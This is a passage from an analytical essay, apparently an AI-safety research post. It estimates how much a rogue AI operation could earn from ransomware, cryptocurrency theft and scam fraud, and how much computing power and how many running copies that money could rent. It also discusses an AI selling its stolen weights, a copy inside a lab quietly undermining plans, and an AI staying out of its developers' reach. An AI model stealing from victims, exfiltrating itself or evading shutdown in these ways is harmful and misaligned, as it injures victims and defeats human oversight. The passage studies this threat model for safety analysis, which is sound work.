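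Beta would have reasons to pay even less. It would be buying stolen property that Alpha's lawyers could pursue, from a seller that had already betrayed one owner. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, suggested that the copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans. Beta would have to worry about the same thing in the copy it bought. It would also pay only for Alice's advantage over the best model anyone can download for free. Alice could sell its weights again, but the next buyer would face two established competitors, so each copy would sell for less than the one before.

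## Working out an estimate and judging what it would buy

An estimate of what an illicit AI operation could earn can start from what criminals take now, allow for automation, and then subtract what freezing, slow cash-out and launderers cost:

kept revenue = (1 − c) × min(K, sum over crimes of W × s × g × (1 − f))

Every amount is for one year.

- W is the present gross take of a market or an enterprise.
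- s is the share of W that the AI takes. If W is a single enterprise and the AI matches it, s is 1.
- g is growth through automation. At 1, the AI does no better than the people whose share it has, and at 2 it takes twice as much.
- f is the fraction that issuers, exchanges or governments freeze or seize.
- K is the cash-out capacity, the most that launderers and buyers will handle for the operation in a year.
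- c is the laundering cost, including the loss from selling quickly at a poor price.

Suppose the AI takes 10% of a $1 billion market, automation doubles that to $200 million, and authorities freeze a quarter, leaving $150 million. If its launderers can handle only $100 million and charge 20%, the AI keeps $80 million of the $200 million its victims lost.

The letters differ slightly from those in the simpler cash-out formula, where Q was the capacity and f covered fees.

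The formula's results are somewhat too high because it treats the inputs as independent and leaves out the operation's running costs, mainly rented computers. A very large theft draws a faster response, so f should rise with the amount stolen. Launderers near capacity can charge more, so c should rise as the take approaches K.

### Matching the largest enterprise

The amount North Korea stole in 2026 is the obvious starting point for someone who thinks an AI could match the best human criminals.

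| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| W | $8.7 billion | What all cryptocurrency hackers stole from January to October 2026 |
| s | 85% | North Korea's share |
| g | 1 | The AI does no better than the human hackers |
| f | 39% | $2.9 billion frozen, seized or returned after the Binance theft, and nothing for the other thefts |
| K | $8 billion | About a tenth of what cryptocurrency launderers handled in 2025 |
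| c | 20% | Between the 10% and 32% that the low and high cases for the Binance coins imply |

The gross take is the $7.4 billion that TRM Labs counts for North Korea in 2026. After freezing, $4.5 billion is left. That is below K, so cash-out doesn't limit the result over a full year:

(1 − 0.20) × min($8 billion, $8.7 billion × 0.85 × 1 × 0.61) ≈ $3.6 billion

This estimate is generous because it assumes the thief eventually spends every coin that nobody froze. If the 18,270 bitcoin left untouched after the Binance theft were never spent, the estimate would fall to about $2.7 billion.

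The choice of year matters more. The table applies the same 20% laundering cost to other periods and assumes that 3% of the stolen money is frozen, as it was after the Bybit theft.

| Period | Gross take | Kept revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January to October 2026 | $7.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| The same months without Binance | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2025, by Chainalysis's count | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
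| Average year from 2017 to 2025 | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion |

So "matching North Korea" can mean from $0.5 billion to $3.6 billion a year. The top figure is the most any such enterprise has taken in one year.

An AI would also be competing with North Korea for the same money, and exchanges have presumably left less of it within hackers' reach since October. If the AI added $7.4 billion to the existing thefts, hackers would be taking about $16 billion a year from exchanges and similar businesses, nearly twice the 2026 figure. If it only displaced North Korea, the total would stay the same, but the AI would have to reach each balance before experienced state hackers did.

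### Ten per cent of a market

Another common approach assumes the AI wins a round share of a market, such as 10%. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of market. Ten per cent of the $820 million that ransomware victims paid in 2025 is $82 million. Ten per cent of the roughly $200 billion a year that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate individuals lose to cybercrime is $20 billion, about 240 times as much.

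The next table uses 11% for f and keeps c at 20% and K at $8 billion. The 11% comes from Binance's research arm, which found that law enforcement and private companies together seized or froze about that share of illicit cryptocurrency volume in 2025, according to Digital Today.

| Pool | W | 10% of it | Kept revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware payments | $0.82 billion | $82 million | $58 million |
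| Online fraud reported to the FBI | $17.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Southeast Asian scam centres | about $40 billion | $4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Individuals' losses worldwide | about $200 billion | $20 billion | $6.4 billion |

The cash-out limit affects only the last row, where the AI would otherwise keep $14 billion. The limit reduces the ratio of the last row to the first from 244 to about 110.

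Some of the gap comes from measurement error, because both totals are uncertain. But even if the true ransomware total were twice the estimate and the true fraud total were half the estimate, the fraud total would still be 61 times the ransomware total.

Most of the gap is real, because ransomware is only one type of crime, while individuals' losses come from card theft, fake investments, romance scams and many other crimes, committed by everyone from petty thieves to conglomerates.

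Taking a tenth of the ransomware market would therefore be a very different achievement from taking a tenth of the fraud market. LockBit averaged $84 million a year, so 10% of ransomware revenue is about what one well-known gang earned. Taking 10% of fraud, or $20 billion a year, would mean matching 100 to 500 large scam centres, if each earns between $40 million and $200 million. No known enterprise has held that much of the fraud market. Because 10% sounds equally modest in both cases, assuming that share is an easy way to reach a large number without defending it.

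A better way to choose s is to ask how many existing enterprises the AI would have to match. A value equal to one or two enterprises assumes only that the AI is skilled enough, but a value equal to several hundred assumes that something limits the growth of human enterprises and wouldn't limit an AI. Anyone who chooses such a value should say what that limit is.

### Ten times as many attempts

Automation should make attempts cheap, so the third case holds the cash-out capacity fixed and lets the AI try ten times as often. Suppose the AI starts out taking $200 million a year, as much as a scam centre at the top of the range (0.5% of the scam centres' $40 billion), and its launderers can handle $250 million. With f at 11% and c at 20%, it initially keeps $142 million.

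How much ten times as many attempts would bring in is uncertain. The evidence allows at least three values of g:

- In 2025 ransomware gangs claimed about 50% more victims and earned roughly the same amount, which suggests a g close to 1.
- In the earlier example based on Herley's model, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 raises the number who pay from 266 to about 690, so g is 2.6.
- If every extra attempt worked as well as the earlier ones, g would be 10.

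| | g = 1 | g = 2.6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out fixed at $250 million | $142 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Unlimited cash-out | $142 million | $370 million | $1.4 billion |

If cash-out stays fixed, making ten times as many attempts raises kept revenue by at most 40%, whether or not victims keep paying at the old rate. At a g of 10, the operation would accumulate another $1.5 billion a year that it couldn't sell, and issuers and police would have more time to find it.

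The growth of fraud suggests that K probably wouldn't stay fixed for several years. In the middle column, the launderers would have to expand by about 85% before cash-out stopped being the limit, and a gang might arrange that in a year or so. In the last column, they would have to expand sevenfold.

### Which inputs move the result

W and s affect the result only through their product, which is the current criminal revenue of whoever the AI is assumed to match. The table shows how much the result changes when one input goes from one end of its plausible range to the other.

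| Input | Range | Effect on kept revenue |
|---|---|---|
| W × s | $40 million (the gang Akira) to $7.4 billion (North Korea in 2026) | 185 times |
| g | 1 to 10 | 10 times |
| f | 0.2% to 45% | 1.8 times |
| c | 10% to 32% | 1.3 times |

The lowest value of f comes from Binance's claim that its 11% is about 55 times the recovery rate for traditional assets, which implies a rate of 0.2% for money that moves through banks. The table omits K because K has no effect until the take reaches it. After that, halving K halves the result.

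The best-measured inputs therefore affect the answer least. Investigators can trace frozen coins to the nearest million dollars, but even a large error in f changes the answer by less than a factor of two. The choice of human enterprise to compare against changes it by more than a factor of a hundred, and no dataset can show which comparison is right.

For a **low** estimate, suppose the AI does as well as the largest ransomware gangs in Coveware's recent caseload, with 6% of the market, or about $49 million. Automation adds nothing, as in 2025, and cash-out is expensive because the AI is a new customer:

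0.68 × $49 million × 0.89 ≈ $30 million

An AI could earn less than this. Most people who try online crime earn very little, and an operation that its computer supplier shut down in the first week would earn nothing.

The **middle** estimate supposes that the AI is as good as the leading human enterprises in three lines of crime at once.

| Crime | W | s | g | Gross take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | $820 million | 10% | 1 | $82 million |
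| Cryptocurrency theft | $600 million, North Korea's average for 2017 to 2025 | 100% | 1 | $600 million |
| Scam-centre fraud | $40 billion | 0.5% | 2.6 | $520 million |

The total is $1.2 billion, well below K, so the result is

0.80 × $1.2 billion × 0.89 ≈ $860 million

Only fraud gets a growth factor above 1, because it is the crime where labour most clearly limits income. The estimate is generous in assuming that the AI would be among the best at all three crimes, which no human enterprise is known to be, but cautious in assuming that it would run only one scam centre, since software could presumably run several. If fraud's growth factor were 1 instead of 2.6, the estimate would be about $630 million, so most of it doesn't depend on automation.

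The **high** estimate is $6.4 billion, the amount the AI would keep if it used all of an assumed cash-out capacity of $8 billion. To do that, it would have to steal about $9 billion a year, more than North Korea took in the first ten months of 2026. This estimate is the least reliable of the three because it depends on a guess that a single operation could use about a tenth of what cryptocurrency launderers handled in 2025. If the AI could use a fifth, and could steal enough to fill that capacity, it would keep $13 billion.

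The formula leaves out the sale of the AI's own weights, which would bring in single payments rather than a yearly income.

A middle-sized operation would be almost invisible in worldwide cybercrime totals. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that an extra $1 billion of damage would raise the total by only about 0.2%, and they think the data are too poor to reveal even much larger increases. Steady totals are therefore weak evidence that no such operation exists. An extra $600 million a year would be much easier to notice in the totals for cryptocurrency theft alone.

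### Common errors

People who mistake damage for criminal revenue usually cite a "cost of cybercrime". The GovAI report's total is $500 billion, but criminals receive at most about $275 billion of it. Ten per cent of their revenue is therefore at most about $27.5 billion, rather than $50 billion. The error can be far larger for single events. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a high estimate of $10 billion for the damage from WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in 2017. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues could trace only $12.8 million in payments to 35 ransomware families over more than four years, about one eight-hundredth as much. A source that includes repair bills, lost sales or security spending is a sign of this error.

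An estimate that uses a record as a bound sets a maximum or minimum without a mechanism to explain it. Some maximums are real, because a thief can't take more from an exchange than its reachable wallets hold, and launderers can handle only so much money, at least for a time.

Removing the largest event from a year's income shows whether most of it came from one haul. North Korea's total for 2026 drops from $7.4 billion to $1.0 billion without the Binance theft, so it isn't a reasonable guide to another year. Worldwide ransomware income in 2024 is a reasonable guide, because it drops by only 8% without the $75 million that one victim paid.

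Companies that sell security products gain publicity from large damage figures, and Lukosiute and colleagues warn that many prominent estimates may be inflated for that reason. Bias can also make an estimate too low. The 11% seizure rate comes from an exchange, which benefits if people believe that cryptocurrency is a bad place to hide stolen money, and Digital Today reports a dispute over how such statistics are calculated. Seizures can also include coins stolen years earlier, and dividing those by one year's crime would make f too high. Replacing 11% with the 3% from Bybit raises kept revenue by only 9%, so the uncertainty about f matters little here, but an inflated W would inflate the result in the same proportion. A total is suspect when it has no published method, or when a dozen news stories all lead back to one company's announcement.

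Counting the same money twice is the hardest error to see, because each figure may be correct. Adding the FBI's fraud total to the scam centres' income counts an American's losses to a Cambodian scam twice. Even careful definitions can overlap, as in the GovAI report's table of cost types, which lists stolen money and ransoms under both "direct" and "response" costs. Anyone who filled in the two rows separately and added them would count each ransom twice. The report's own business estimate avoids this by combining the rows. The clearest sign of double counting is a part that comes out larger than the whole. If there is no such sign, it helps to follow one stolen dollar through the sum and see how many times it appears.

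### What the money would rent

In October 2026, renting an H100, an Nvidia chip that many companies use for AI, cost $2.74 an hour according to an index of transactions at specialist AI cloud companies. The median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

A chip that runs all year uses 8,760 hours, so $1 billion rents

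$1 billion ÷ ($2.74 × 8,760) ≈ 41,700 chips

at the transaction price and about 32,300 at the advertised one. At $2.50, a round figure slightly below both, it would be about 46,000.

An illicit buyer would probably pay at least the advertised price for computing power. Even a rich, legitimate buyer like Anthropic pays extra for flexibility. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that computing power under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" for the company than under its multi-year deals. A seller of multi-year contracts will want to know who the customer is and whether it will still be paying in three years, and an illicit AI operation could not give satisfactory answers.

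| Estimate | Kept revenue | Chips for a year at $2.74 | Chips for a year at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $30 million | 1,200 | 970 |
| Middle | $860 million | 35,800 | 27,800 |
| High | $6.4 billion | 267,000 | 207,000 |

Estimating how many working copies the chips could run takes more guesswork. Suppose a very large model fills 100 chips, which can run 200 copies at once. At the advertised price, those chips cost $3.1 million a year, or about $15,500 per copy. The low estimate would then pay for about 1,900 copies, the middle one for 56,000 and the high one for 410,000. The high figure is about the number of workers the GovAI researchers think scam centres employ, but hundreds of times smaller than the population Holden Karnofsky imagines. A smaller model would need fewer chips, so the number of copies could be several times larger.

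Renting a copy costs $15,500 a year, while each member of the modeled ten-person ransomware group brings in $210,000 before costs. An AI that could earn a tenth of that per copy would cover the rent and have money left for more copies, so the number of copies could grow quickly at first.

The operation would stop growing when extra copies no longer raised the revenue it kept. In the case with fixed cash-out, ten times as many attempts brought in at most $58 million more. If those extra attempts needed 5,000 more copies, renting them would cost about $77 million, so expanding would lose money. The supply of victims or launderers would limit the operation well before the price of chips mattered much.

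### Against what AI companies spend

All three estimates are small compared with the cost of developing AI. Nolan reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those expenses come to about $190 million a day, so a stolen $1 billion would cover a little over five days. The low estimate would cover less than four hours, the middle one four and a half days, and the high one about a month. The expenses include $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation programme. Without those charges, each period would be about an eighth longer.

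Price cuts and discounts alone lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is more than two thirds of what the AI would bring in over a whole year under the middle estimate.

The gap is even wider when the estimates are compared with future commitments. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in planned spending, most of it for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The middle estimate is about 0.1% of the $895 billion, and the high one is 0.7%. The commitments run over many years, so a yearly comparison would narrow the gap. If Anthropic spread the $895 billion evenly over ten years, the high estimate would be about 7% of each year's spending.

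Anthropic's sales also show that an AI can earn much more legally than by stealing. The company's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion within a year, and at $17 billion a quarter it takes in more than the high estimate every five weeks. Customers pay willingly, and the money doesn't get frozen or need laundering. An AI that only wanted to control a lot of computing power might do better by being useful to a company that buys computing power.

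### Could anyone stop the money from being spent?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether it is easier to stop the crime or the purchase of computing power. One side argues that governments will never stop online crime but could make it hard to spend the proceeds on computing power. Its sellers are businesses with addresses and licences, and a law can require them to check their customers. An operation also gets easier to notice as it runs more copies of the AI. And if governments were alarmed enough to slow down AI development, they could presumably also restrict rogue systems' access to computing power.

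The other side replies that a very large number of suitable chips are already scattered around the world, and that a few countries with lax rules would be enough to keep some of them available. They think governments could keep such an operation small but would struggle to eliminate it, and they accept that it couldn't compete with companies that own far more chips. One of them thinks capable AI systems at large would make a serious attempt to slow AI development somewhat less likely to work.

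Much of this disagreement seems to be about the size of the operation. At the low estimate, it needs about 1,000 chips. The price survey alone found 34 companies advertising H100s, so watching every customer of that size would be a lot of work. At the high estimate, it needs more than 200,000 chips. Few sellers could supply that many, and an unknown customer asking for them would attract attention. Refusing one customer is also much easier than preventing thousands of frauds. So purchases probably become easier to stop as the stolen sum grows, and those who call the purchase the weak point are more likely to be right about large operations than small ones.

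If they are right, the high estimate overstates what the money is worth to the AI. An operation that kept $6.4 billion but could find sellers for only 10,000 chips would spend about $310 million on them at the advertised price, and could not use the rest for computing. The formula omits this limit. One could add a term after K for the most computing power that sellers will provide, but nobody has measured that amount.

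### Enough for what?

If one installation costs about $3 million a year, even the low estimate would pay for nine. For a system whose only goal is to keep running somewhere its developers can't switch it off, $30 million a year would probably be plenty, and the main danger would be losing its suppliers.

The middle estimate of $860 million would also employ 4,300 people at $200,000 a year each, if they were willing to work for such an employer or didn't know who it was. Influence is harder to price, since a small payment to the right official might achieve more than an expensive campaign.

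A state can also use stolen money to pay for weapons, as North Korea's missile programme shows. But North Korea already had the engineers, factories and territory. An AI with the same money would have to find all of those first, and many of the people who could supply them would refuse to deal with it.

Every estimate looks small for building a rival to the leading AI models. The high estimate would give the AI a large research budget for a year, but Anthropic spends that much in about a month and has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A thief that already had a capable model wouldn't need to start from nothing, and cheap improvements to its own software might matter more than extra chips. But it would still be trying to catch up with companies that can outspend it many times over.

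Timing could change some of these judgements. For a system that needed its first few hundred chips quickly, $30 million in the first month might be more useful than $860 million spread over a year.
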